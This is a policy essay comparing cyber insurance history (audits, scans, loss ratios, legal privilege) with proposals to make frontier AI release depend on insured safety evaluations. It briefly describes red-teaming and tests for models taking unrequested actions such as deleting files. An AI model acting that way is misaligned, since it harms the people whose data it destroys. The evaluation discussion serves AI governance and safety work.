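# Making Liability Insurance for Frontier AI Depend on Safety Evaluations: Lessons from Cyber Insurance

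## Background: security audits in cyber insurance and the proposed AI equivalent

Cyber insurance covers businesses against hacking, data theft and computer failure. It pays for the business's own losses and, under most policies, for claims that customers and others bring against the business. Some cyber insurers inspect an applicant's computer security and refuse to issue a policy until the applicant has fixed the faults they find. Several writers on AI governance want liability insurers, who pay for harm that a policyholder does to others, to treat developers of the most capable AI models similarly. A developer would need satisfactory safety evaluations to get cover, and would need cover to release its model.

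Cyber insurance goes back almost thirty years. Insurers began with demanding audits, dropped most of them, and returned to firm requirements after heavy losses.

### How a company gets a cyber policy

Marlow Parts, an invented company, sells tractor parts online, employs 150 people and holds the details of 80,000 customers. Its largest buyer, a maker of farm machinery, will sign a supply contract only if Marlow carries cyber insurance. So Marlow goes to a broker, who arranges policies with insurers and usually earns a percentage of the price.

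Marlow first fills in an application form about its revenue, industry, past claims and security. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan), a history of the market up to 2005, describes some forms with about 250 questions, ranging from the IT budget to whether staff know they could be disciplined for breaking the email policy.

An underwriter, the person who decides for the insurer whether to accept a customer and on what terms, then assesses Marlow. Software now does much of this work. Coalition, an American company that sells cyber insurance, scans each applicant's systems from the outside while it prepares a quote. Suppose the scan shows that Marlow has left a remote-login service open to the internet, running software with a known flaw. Coalition typically marks such critical findings as "contingencies", which the applicant must fix before it can get a policy, and provides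 technical details and repair instructions.

Marlow closes the service. The insurer also requires multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password, and Marlow turns it on. Both repairs are coverage conditions, which an insurer requires before it binds a policy or while the policy runs. The insurer checks again and binds the policy, which commits it to the coverage and changes its bargaining position. Before binding, it could turn Marlow away and lose only one sale, but now it must pay for covered losses or find a ground in the contract for refusing.

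Marlow pays a premium of $25,000 for the year. The policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $2 million, so if an attack costs $2.6 million, Marlow pays the remaining $600,000 itself. Exclusions are clauses that remove a type of loss from cover, such as losses from acts of war. The policy expires after twelve months. At renewal, the insurer can scan Marlow again, raise the premium, add a condition or decline to offer another policy.

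Inspections help an insurer tell careful applicants from careless ones. Suppose Marlow has a 2% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year and a careless competitor has a 10% chance. Their expected losses are $20,000 and $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell the two apart might charge each of them $60,000. The competitor buys the policy, Marlow does not, and the insurer collects $60,000 against an expected loss of $100,000. This is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier applicants to seek cover when the insurer cannot distinguish them from safer ones. In the standard economic model, which Majuca and colleagues apply to cyber cover, the insurer responds by offering expensive full cover and cheap partial cover, and careful firms end up with less insurance than they would like.

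Moral hazard arises after binding, when an insured party has less reason to take care because someone else will pay for its losses. Marlow's managers, for example, put off the next round of software updates because they know the company's insurer will pay for most of a breach. Majuca and colleagues call adverse selection a problem of hidden information and moral hazard one of hidden action, and they point out that the remedies differ in cost. An insurer can sort applicants with an inspection that it may not have to repeat often, but it has to keep monitoring policyholders to know whether they still take care. A check before binding therefore addresses adverse selection better than moral hazard.

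### Audits, questionnaires and scans

The earliest internet policy with a firm date is AIG's Internet Security Liability policy. In *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (Wells, 2018), Steven Haase, the Atlanta insurance agent who helped create it, says he and a friend at AIG launched it on 15 April 1997 at an insurance convention in Honolulu, and that rivals were about two years behind. Majuca and colleagues date the first "hacker insurance" to 1998, but the two dates probably refer to different products. Haase's policy covered liability to others, while the 1998 products mostly covered the buyer's own losses and came from partnerships between technology firms and insurers. One of these was closer to a product guarantee and paid at most $20,000 per incident. Another, from the insurer Cigna with Cisco and NetSolve, already required the client to buy a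 security assessment and monitoring as a condition of coverage.

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) also starts in 1997 and describes the years to 2006 as experimental. Insurers then had almost no claims to learn from. An AIG executive recalled pricing an attack that knocks a website offline by analogy with a fire, and admitted that the estimate of how often it would happen "was a complete guess". Audits supplied some of the missing information. The insurer Hiscox assessed applicants and their internet providers before deciding whether to issue a policy. AIG took 25% off the premium for customers with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association. The broker InsureTrust sent its own auditors to test clients' networks and told the clients how to rebuild them.

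A full assessment covered much more than the form. According to Majuca and colleagues, the applicant provided a network diagram and its written security policies. Assessors reviewed the premises, hiring procedures and disaster recovery plans, scanned the network for weaknesses, and wrote a report with recommended fixes. A Chubb manager told CIO Insight's *Insuring Security* (2003) that the assessment was "an enormous effort" and that senior people at the applicant had to approve such scrutiny.

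These audits did give way to questionnaires, though earlier than the usual explanation implies. That explanation is competition. Woods and Wolff describe an influx of insurers between 2007 and 2017 that produced a soft market, a period when cover is cheap and insurers compete for customers. Firms bought from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and required the fewest controls. But by September 2005 PropertyCasualty360's *Cyber Coverage Potential Boundless* (2005) was already reporting, from a consultant's survey of the market, that insurers seldom demanded an assessment before writing cover and that the requirement had been more common in past years. In the same article an underwriter said that cyber prices had not softened as other lines had. (Majuca and colleagues, writing at about this time, present thorough assessment as normal practice. They rely partly on AIG and InsureTrust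 documents from 2001 to 2003, which may be why.)

Cost probably explains the first retreat better. Woods and Wolff cite an insurer's estimate from 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients avoid losses. CIO Insight put the cheapest small-business policy at about $1,000 a year. Even at 30 per cent, that leaves only $300, too little to pay for a security auditor's visit. As insurers moved towards smaller customers, they had to stop the visits, and competition then kept them from starting again.

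By the end of the soft market, insurers did little to assess applicants' security. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and found that large clients often skipped the form. Several underwriters questioned the client on a shared phone call, and some questions went unanswered. Brokers steered applicants towards the least demanding insurer. On-site audits were rare but still in use. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) reports that, of nine British underwriters, eight used self-reported forms, seven used phone calls, three used external audits and one used on-site audits. The sample is small, but the order from most to least common is clear enough.

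Claims then rose sharply in 2019 and 2020 because of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The losses were still affecting insurers' accounts in 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that insurers had not expected this and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In this "hard" market, where cover was scarce and expensive, insurers could make demands again. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, drew on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals, mainly in Britain. They found that insurers had raised the security standards they required before purchase, especially for multi-factor authentication and secure backups. Some organisations could no longer get cover, in certain industries regardless of how good their security was.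 Woods and Wolff cite reports that insurers also required endpoint detection and response, which is software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack.

Whether insurers imposed security controls before or after they started losing money matters for the AI argument. Evidence from Woods and Wolff and from Mott and colleagues suggests that insurers relied on light questionnaires through most of the 2010s, while they were making money, and imposed controls such as multi-factor authentication once they had started losing it. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, instead credits insurers with foresight, arguing that multi-factor authentication became standard because insurers in the 2010s grew nervous about a risk they could not assess.

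External scanning spread over the same years. Specialist agencies that underwrite on an insurer's behalf began asking applicants for little more than an email domain and collected the rest by scanning the internet. By 2020, at least one was warning policyholders about exposed systems. More recently, some insurers have made agreements with cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose data can show whether a customer has a given security control switched on. Woods and Wolff make clear that the new methods supplement the old ones. Many insurers with access to cloud data still ask applicants to fill in the form, perhaps because written answers carry weight if a claim ends up in court.

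*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurance industry's research association, includes Allianz's account of turning away a financial firm with inadequate protection on its computers and network, and an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access. But the report also says that most insurers still have a limited view of what happens inside their clients' systems.

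### What an AI insurer would examine

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models. An evaluation is a structured test of such a model, and an insurer would care about two kinds.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or to solve the laboratory problems that someone growing a dangerous virus would face. They often use a version that does not refuse, because refusals would hide the underlying ability. A safeguard evaluation measures how well protections prevent misuse or unwanted behaviour. Testers may try to get harmful help from the model with its protections in place, which is called red-teaming. They may also watch whether it does things that nobody asked for, such as deleting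 files.

Marlow Parts offers a rough parallel. The 80,000 customer records determine how bad a breach could be, and the login protection affects how likely one is. No insurer would refuse to cover Marlow merely because it holds customer records, but an insurer might well require stronger login protection for 80,000 records than for 800. Similarly, an insurer can use a high score on a capability evaluation to judge how much harm is possible, and therefore how strong the safeguards need to be, rather than treating the score as a failure.

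The two kinds of insurance differ in who bears the damage from an attack. When criminals lock Marlow's files, Marlow bears much of the damage, so it has its own reasons to prevent it. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients are harmed, and the developer bears the loss only if a court makes it pay.

### The two links in the proposal

Evaluations can determine whether a model is released only if the insurer makes cover depend on them and a release gate makes release depend on cover. A release gate is a rule or contract that bars a developer from releasing a model until a requirement is met.

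Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues for tying insurance cover to evaluations. In Trout's view, insurers should require a robust safety and security standard before issuing any policy, and should use red-teaming to keep up with a technology that changes quickly. Trout notes that testing a live AI system is cheap compared with testing a nuclear power plant. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and certification, but finished the underlying research before joining and without AIUC's money.

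Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would hold to such a standard. They argue that brokers and clients will press for light assessments, as they did in cyber, and that there is little agreement about which AI safeguards work. Trout answers that cyber insurers eventually settled on a few controls and started scanning continuously. Both accounts are accurate but for different years, because insurers asked for little while customers could easily go elsewhere and for more once cover was scarce. Anyone forecasting what AI insurers will do therefore has to state which of those markets they assume.

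Trout suggests that government could require developers to insure against catastrophic risk if voluntary arrangements fail. Such a mandate would make release depend on insurance only if it barred uninsured developers from releasing models.

Both links may already exist in a modest form among small AI vendors. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes vendors that need insurance to win contracts with large companies and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it at the time.) Companies that customers trust to pay claims themselves have less need for insurance to win contracts. In the paper's own example, Microsoft reassured customers of its Copilot tools in late 2023 by promising to cover copyright claims itself, and OpenAI and Adobe soon made similar promises.

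The proposal fails unless release depends on insurance cover and cover depends on safety evaluations. If cover does not depend on evaluations, developers will buy from the insurer with the shortest application form, and the insurance requirement will stop only those who cannot afford cover. If release does not depend on cover, a developer that fails the evaluations can release the model uninsured. Woods and Moore note that insurers can influence a policyholder only until switching insurer or going without cover becomes the better option. Motorola's head of information security reached that point in 2003. He told CIO Insight that cover would have cost several million dollars and that a large company was probably better off spending the money on its own protection.

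Cyber insurers have long made cover depend on security, but there is little experience of making cover a condition of doing business. Pain and Romanosky cite estimates for North America and Europe that 60–70% of companies with revenues above $1 billion buy cyber cover, against 10–20% of those with revenues between $10 million and $100 million. The rest operate without it. Some companies buy cover because a customer or supplier requires it, but Pain and Romanosky observe that some go without when their contracts don't require it. Marlow's supply contract is about as strong as this pressure usually gets. If Marlow fails the insurer's check, it loses its largest buyer but can still sell tractor parts to everyone else.

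## Did insurers' security requirements reduce cyber losses?

Security requirements probably prevented some losses, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. After the ransomware claims of 2020 and 2021, American insurers raised their prices and demanded better security at the same renewals, and by 2022 their results had recovered. Higher prices alone can explain almost all of that recovery.

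### The loss record

A loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums earned, as a percentage. An insurer with a loss ratio of 60% pays out $60 of every $100 it earns in premiums, leaving $40 for staff, brokers' commission and profit.

American insurers have filed cyber figures with state regulators since 2015. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents those regulators, publishes the totals. The premiums and policy counts below come from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021 and 2025) and, for the latest year, from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). They leave out foreign insurers that sell into the United States. Including those insurers would bring the 2025 premium to about $9.5 billion.

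| Year | Premium ($ billion) | Policies (million) | Loss ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 43 (standalone policies only) |
| 2017 | 1.89 | 2.60 | 32.4 |
| 2018 | 2.03 | 3.00 | about 35 |
| 2019 | 2.26 | 3.31 | 44.6 |
| 2020 | 2.75 | 4.02 | 66.9 |
| 2021 | 4.83 | 3.75 | about 66 |
| 2022 | 7.26 | 3.91 | 45 |
| 2023 | 7.25 | 4.37 | 42 |
| 2024 | 7.08 | 4.37 | 48.7 |
| 2025 | 7.46 | 5.84 | 53 |

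The loss ratios come from different sources, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful. The 2016 figure is from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens*, the 2019 and 2020 figures are NAIC averages for the 20 largest insurance groups, and the 2022 and 2023 figures are from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*.

The 2017 ratio of 32.4% is surprisingly low, because that was the year of NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine through companies around the world. The jump came in 2020, when the largest groups' ratios ranged from 24.6% to 114.1% and three were above 100%. The ratio has been rising again since 2023.

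An individual insurer's loss ratio varies too much from year to year to distinguish good underwriting from luck. The Starr group's was 0% in 2023, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024), then 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025. Market-wide figures, meanwhile, can be too low when first published. The insurer Tokio Marine HCC warned in its *cyber market report 2024* (2024) that cyber losses on package policies, which bundle cyber with other cover, can grow by 50% or more after the year closes. The reported 2023 loss ratio for these policies was 35.5%, and growth on that scale would take it above 50%.

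### Prices, controls or attackers

Higher prices, better security and a lull in attacks could each have lowered the loss ratio after 2021. If higher prices were the cause, claims per policyholder need not have fallen, and the ratio should worsen once prices drop. If the controls insurers required were the cause, claims should have fallen most among the firms that had to add them, and the improvement should outlast the high prices. A lull in attacks should have reduced losses at uninsured firms too, and the improvement should have ended when attacks picked up again.

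Higher prices could explain nearly all of the fall in the cyber loss ratio in 2022. ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* cites figures from Aon, a large broker, showing that insurers earned 45% more premium per policy on standalone cyber policies that year and 49% more on package policies. If claims per policy had not changed, a 45% increase in premium would have lowered the loss ratio from about 66% in 2021 to 45.5% in 2022. The actual 2022 ratio was 45%.

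Total claims did not fall either. Multiplying the loss ratio by a rough estimate of earned premiums (the average of that year's and the previous year's written premiums) gives claims of about $1.7 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021, $2.7 billion in 2022, $3.0 billion in 2023 and $3.9 billion in 2025. Some of this growth reflects insurers selling more cover. Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Records First-Ever Premium Decline* (2025) cites an analysis by AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, that premiums grew much faster than prices in the hard market because demand was rising. Even so, the loss ratio improved while total claims kept rising.

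The best aggregate evidence that security controls reduced losses is that claims became less frequent. In Aon's figures for 2022, claims per policy fell 12% for standalone cover and 7% for package cover. But insurers were also raising deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays first. If an insurer raises a company's deductible from $10,000 to $50,000, a $30,000 incident that would previously have produced a claim probably no longer does, even if the company's security hasn't changed. In its 2021 report, the NAIC recorded higher deductibles, as well as limits cut from $10 million to $5 million in some industries.

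Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments by victims of all kinds fell by about 40% in 2022 and then passed $1 billion in 2023. So part of the fall in claims probably had nothing to do with insurance. But the loss ratio fell again in 2023, when ransom payments had rebounded and insurance prices had stopped rising quickly. Better security might explain that second fall, since a lull in attacks can't.

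Better controls may also have reduced ransom payments. Aon's American customers paid 77% less per ransom on average in 2024, which the NAIC attributes to better controls and better negotiation. Backups are a plausible reason, since a company that can restore its own files has less need to pay. But there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from backups and how much from negotiation.

The years since 2023 are a further test, because prices fell while the controls presumably stayed in place. According to the NAIC, the average premium for a primary cyber policy, which pays before any other, fell by about 9% in 2025. If claims had not changed, that would have raised the loss ratio on primary policies from about 49% to 54%, but it rose to 57%. Higher claims account for the rest of the increase. The number of claims rose by almost 40% in 2024 and by another 20% in 2025, to 56,323.

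Counting claims can mislead because losses can rise even as claims become less frequent. Hinton quotes figures from the insurer Chubb for large companies, those with at least $1 billion in revenue. Between 2024 and 2025, their claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, so the cost per policy rose from about $330,000 to $440,000. Among small and midsize companies, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

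The required controls may still have reduced losses. If attacks were getting worse in 2022, the controls could explain why claims per policy held steady instead of rising. The market totals cannot show whether the controls helped, because they do not compare firms that added them with firms that did not.

### Studies of particular controls

Studies of individual firms can make that comparison, but they have a selection problem. Careful firms buy more security products, but they also suffer fewer incidents because they train their staff, replace old computers and employ people who notice trouble. Comparing buyers with non-buyers therefore overstates how much the products reduce incidents.

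The British government reports that organisations with the five basic controls covered by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malicious software.

A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. Careful habits alone seem unlikely to produce such a gap, but differences in size and type of policy can produce one nearly as large. Chubb's largest American customers made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, compared with about 1 per 100 across the domestic market as a whole. That difference does not show that large companies are ten times worse at security. The British figure makes no visible adjustment for size, industry or policy type, so it is good evidence that certified firms claim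 less often but much weaker evidence of how far certification would reduce a careless firm's claims.

Estimates of how well multi-factor authentication works vary widely. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Microsoft researchers led by Lucas Meyer studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity and estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. The second comparison controls for selection fairly well, because passwords had leaked in both groups, with and without multi-factor authentication.

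The broker Marsh McLennan found a far smaller effect on whole companies. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), it matched North American customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Customers that used multi-factor authentication for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, a reduction of roughly 29%.

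Both estimates may be right. Microsoft measured whether an attacker got into a particular account, but an attacker who fails there can still exploit an outdated server or talk the help desk into resetting a login. Questionnaires also add error because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, they often miss how a company has configured a control. A firm that protects its email but not its backup server can honestly tick "yes". The 29% estimate matters more to insurers because they pay for breaches of companies, not of individual accounts.

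Marsh McLennan's strongest result was for "hardening", which means switching off unneeded services and replacing unsafe default settings. Customers that did this were about 5.6 times less likely to suffer an attack. Hardening may look more effective than multi-factor authentication partly because different kinds of firms adopted each. Hardening takes skill and patience, so firms that do it probably have good security staff. By 2023 even careless firms had multi-factor authentication, because they couldn't get insurance without it.

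Insurers' own scans avoid the problem of optimistic answers. Coalition reported in 2024 that policyholders with remote desktop software exposed to the internet were about 2.5 times as likely as others to make a claim. Marlow had to fix this fault before it could get its policy. Exposed software invites attacks because criminals search the internet for it. But a firm that leaves remote access open has probably neglected other security measures too, and closing the opening won't fix those.

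The NAIC also cites research by Marsh McLennan and the security company Searchlight Cyber, which found that any mention of an organisation on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data, predicts insurance losses. This may help insurers choose customers, but it gives customers little guidance on what to do, since large organisations attract more mentions and more attacks whatever their security.

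Insurers could test a control's effect much better by comparing claims from customers with different renewal dates. If an insurer starts requiring the control at every renewal from 1 January, customers who renew in January must install it at once, while those who renewed in December have almost a year longer. The month a firm first bought a policy has little to do with how careful it is, so a difference in claims over that year would come mostly from the control. No insurer appears to have published such a comparison.

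### How lawyers kept the answers from insurers

Insurers pay for thousands of breach investigations, and each could record which controls the victim had and how the attacker got past them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, to explain why much of this information never reaches the insurers.

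Suppose criminals break into Marlow's computer systems. Marlow calls its insurer's hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer from its approved list. The lawyer, rather than Marlow, hires the forensic firm because American law protects communications made to obtain legal advice and some documents prepared for a lawsuit. Customers who later sue Marlow may therefore be unable to get the investigators' findings.

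That protection is easily lost. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach, partly because the bank had shared it widely and would have needed such a report for business reasons anyway. According to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, many lawyers have responded by telling investigators not to write a full report, or to leave out recommendations, and by limiting who sees the findings. Sharing the findings with the insurer could also weaken the protection. The insurer may therefore pay for the lawyer, the investigators and the loss without learning whether Marlow's multi-factor authentication was switched on.

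Each of these choices helps the lawyer's client, but together they leave insurers with good records of what breaches cost and poor information about what would have prevented the breaches. In their later article on AI, Schwarcz and Wolff say that even insurers' claims files often lack reliable information about which safeguards were in place at the time.

Liability claims slow insurers' learning further. Aon found that lawsuits and other third-party claims make up a growing share of cyber claims, which therefore take longer to settle. An insurer covering AI developers would face almost entirely third-party claims. The secrecy problem would also be worse, because the developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to avoid putting a safeguard's failure in writing.

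### Did insurers reduce risk or only price it?

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers did more to limit their customers' liability than to reduce the risk of an attack. Insurers lacked data, could not assess customers well and did not know which controls worked, so most set premiums by revenue and industry. If a company spends $40,000 on better security and its premium stays at $25,000, the company pays for the improvement while the insurer gets much of the benefit. Putting a lawyer in charge after a breach, however, does reduce what the company might owe in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same in AI, where insurers might supply lawyers and demand "symbolic safeguards" that look good in litigation.

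Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more favourable to insurers. Trout argues that insurers are competent at pricing risks they know about, even when they cannot measure them precisely, but fail badly with risks that never occurred to them. Trout puts cyberattacks in the first group, citing a loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017 despite NotPetya, and the fact that premiums did not rise much after the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers worldwide. Trout puts the losses of 2020 and 2021 in the second group because they resulted from the pandemic, when staff moved to home working almost overnight and criminals exploited the confusion.

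The NotPetya argument does not survive some arithmetic. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion. American cyber insurers wrote $1.89 billion of premium in 2017, and 32.4% of that is about $600 million, for all cyber claims of every kind. Most of the NotPetya loss must have landed somewhere else, and much of it landed on property insurers. The drug maker Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under property policies. So the low ratio shows that cyber insurers escaped NotPetya, and it tells us little about whether they had priced it. (Trout's own yardstick is that a ratio below 40% suggests overpricing.)

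The pandemic is a better explanation, but only a partial one. It probably made an existing problem much worse. Reinsurance News reports that AM Best also connects the ransomware surge with weak security for remote work. But the loss ratio had already risen by 12 points between 2017 and 2019, before any lockdown. Insurance Thought Leadership projected a loss ratio at Lloyd's of London of 129% for policies sold in 2019, against 37% for those sold in 2015. Policies sold in 2019 ran into 2020, so the pandemic accounts for some of that increase.

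Loss ratios returned to pre-pandemic levels because customers were paying far more for coverage. Domestic insurers wrote $2.26 billion in premiums in 2019 and $7.08 billion in 2024, and the average premium per policy more than doubled. These figures contradict Trout's claim that loss ratios and premiums have both returned to pre-pandemic levels, which would support the idea of a one-off shock. The loss ratio also passed 50% again in 2025, when there was no pandemic.

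Still, Trout is right that cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, a point that Schwarcz and Wolff rather underrate. The American Academy of Actuaries puts average loss ratios for 2022 to 2024 between 40% and 50%. Insurers also corrected their worst mistake within about two years, mostly by repricing, which they could do without knowing which controls work.

Trout also concedes that accurate prices for the whole market are little evidence that the price for any one policyholder is accurate. This removes much of the disagreement. An insurer can charge the right total to 10,000 customers while having only a vague idea which of them will be hacked, and the cyber record looks roughly like that. This would work much less well with a handful of frontier AI developers, because there would be too few customers for pricing errors to average out. A scheme that decides whether a particular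 model may be released depends on judging individual risks, which is what cyber insurers have been worst at.

The data don't fully support the claim that insurers did not reduce risk. The claim fits the light questionnaires of the 2010s better than the hard market, when companies needed multi-factor authentication even to get a quote, according to Leader's Edge (2026), an insurance brokers' magazine. Some companies must have installed it for that reason, and the Microsoft study is strong evidence that it stops account theft. The NAIC concluded in 2024 that higher prices and tighter terms had improved security, but it gave no before-and-after measurements. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in a public comment that cyber insurance was "failing to improve cybersecurity behavior". It seems most likely that a few compulsory controls brought a modest benefit, but nobody has shown its size.

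### Requirements since 2022

Cyber insurance prices peaked in mid-2022. By the first quarter of 2026, US prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. According to Hinton, the NAIC calls the market "the inverse of the 2021 hard market". Losses rose in both periods, but insurers responded in 2021 by raising prices, while this time they have kept cutting them.

The NAIC noted in 2025 that buyers were seeking higher limits and lower deductibles, so financial terms had begun to ease. It is harder to tell whether insurers have also relaxed their security requirements, because regulators' filings cover premiums, claims, losses and policies but not the controls insurers demanded. The basic requirements have probably survived. Leader's Edge describes multi-factor authentication as standard for any company that uses digital tools, and an insurer loses few customers by requiring something nearly all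 of them have. Competition would be more likely to make insurers cut expensive steps, such as checking whether the answers on the application form are true.

Overall scrutiny can also decline without any insurer relaxing its rules, if the market grows through policies that received little scrutiny to begin with. Most of the policies added in 2025 were endorsements, which are small amounts of cyber cover attached to another business policy. Endorsements now make up 63% of policies and 4% of premium, an average of about $80 each. That is too little to pay for a proper examination of a customer's security. The loss ratio on endorsements is still low, but it nearly doubled in 2025, from 10.2% to 19.1%.

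AI has made security checks done before an insurer binds a policy go out of date faster. The NAIC, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that attackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a software flaw in 2018 and now take about 10 hours. If Marlow passes its scan in January and a new flaw appears in March, the January result does not protect it against that flaw. Scanning would have to continue during the policy year to catch the flaw, and Marlow would have to repair it within hours.

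Attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached its limit in late October. Insurers had been warned in early September, when the rating agency Moody's pointed out that premiums were falling while AI attacks accelerated (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). In mid-November, Coalition warned that such attacks could raise both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*).

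By early December, insurers had mostly issued public warnings, and there was no sign of a market-wide tightening like that of 2020 and 2021. CRC Group, a wholesale broker, had expected soft conditions through 2026 unless a very large loss intervened, and its *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* (2026) named widespread AI-enabled fraud as one possible trigger. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which underpricing continues, losses build up for a year or two, and insurers then raise premiums sharply and tighten their standards. This would repeat the sequence of 2019 to 2021, when security requirements came after the losses.

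Some of the new losses may never show up in cyber insurers' results. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) opens with an employee on a video call with someone who appears to be the chief executive of the parent company. Requiring a second proof of identity at login doesn't prevent this kind of deception, because the employee has logged in properly and believes the request comes from the boss. Standard cyber policies often exclude or sharply limit the resulting losses, which fall on a separate crime policy if the victim has one.

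It is also early to judge the effect of new requirements. Most cyber policies run for a year, so an insurer that rewrote its requirements in October 2026 will not have applied them to all its customers until October 2027.

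## Making a model's release depend on liability cover

If an insurer refuses to cover a frontier model, the developer can still release it and pay for any damage out of its own money. Marlow Parts closed its remote-login service at its insurer's demand because it would otherwise have lost a supply contract with its biggest customer. Frontier developers currently face very little pressure of that kind.

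### Who could insist on cover

Some companies bought cyber insurance because a contract with a customer or supplier required it, but many others went without. Neither the United States nor Britain had a general law requiring cyber cover, and there is little sign that shareholders insisted on it.

Customers probably have less power over a frontier developer than Marlow's buyer has over Marlow. A bank that refuses to buy from an uninsured developer stops one sale, but the developer can still release the model to everyone else. The bank also worries mainly about its own losses, so it wants compensation if the model deletes its files but has no commercial reason to care whether a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. The developer can address the bank's concern with an indemnity, a promise to pay certain claims on the bank's behalf. Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit,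 according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A customer with an unlimited indemnity from a rich company gains little if that company also has an insurance policy with a limit, at least while the company stays solvent.

Cloud companies that resell models could put more pressure on developers to get liability cover, since a developer would lose much of its market if none of them sold its models. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would be delaying releases by companies they have a stake in.

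Investors had an obvious chance to insist on liability cover in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. In it the company told prospective shareholders that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Investors still bought the shares, and the offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

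This makes some financial sense for shareholders, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. A disaster that costs ten times what the company is worth hurts them no more than one that just bankrupts it. Shareholders who did want more insurance could not have forced the company to buy it. According to the filing, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can generally elect a majority of the board.

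Lenders are more likely to insist on liability cover, because they don't share in the profits from a risky release and loan agreements commonly require the borrower to carry insurance. But these agreements usually specify ordinary kinds of insurance, so a bank would have to decide to add cover for catastrophic AI liability.

That leaves an insurance mandate, a law that requires a developer to carry a stated amount of liability cover. With car insurance, the law forbids driving without cover, and in many places the police can take an uninsured car off the road. An AI mandate would likewise have to forbid releasing a model without cover, because a developer who faced only a fine could pay it and release the model anyway.

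### What developers are liable for now

The value of liability insurance to a developer depends on what courts would make the developer pay. For AI that is still very uncertain.

The most general ground for suing a developer is negligence. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused the loss. The developer will reply that the criminal caused it, or that the hospital should have updated its servers. If the attack cost the hospital money but injured nobody and damaged no physical property, many American courts would limit or reject the claim for that reason alone.

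Product liability is tougher on manufacturers in principle, because a victim can sometimes win without proving carelessness. The victim still has to prove a defect, and for a design defect that often means showing that a safer design was feasible. Judges developed these rules for physical goods and have disagreed about whether they apply to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot app go forward, but this early ruling settles little about liability for a general-purpose model that a criminal has misused.

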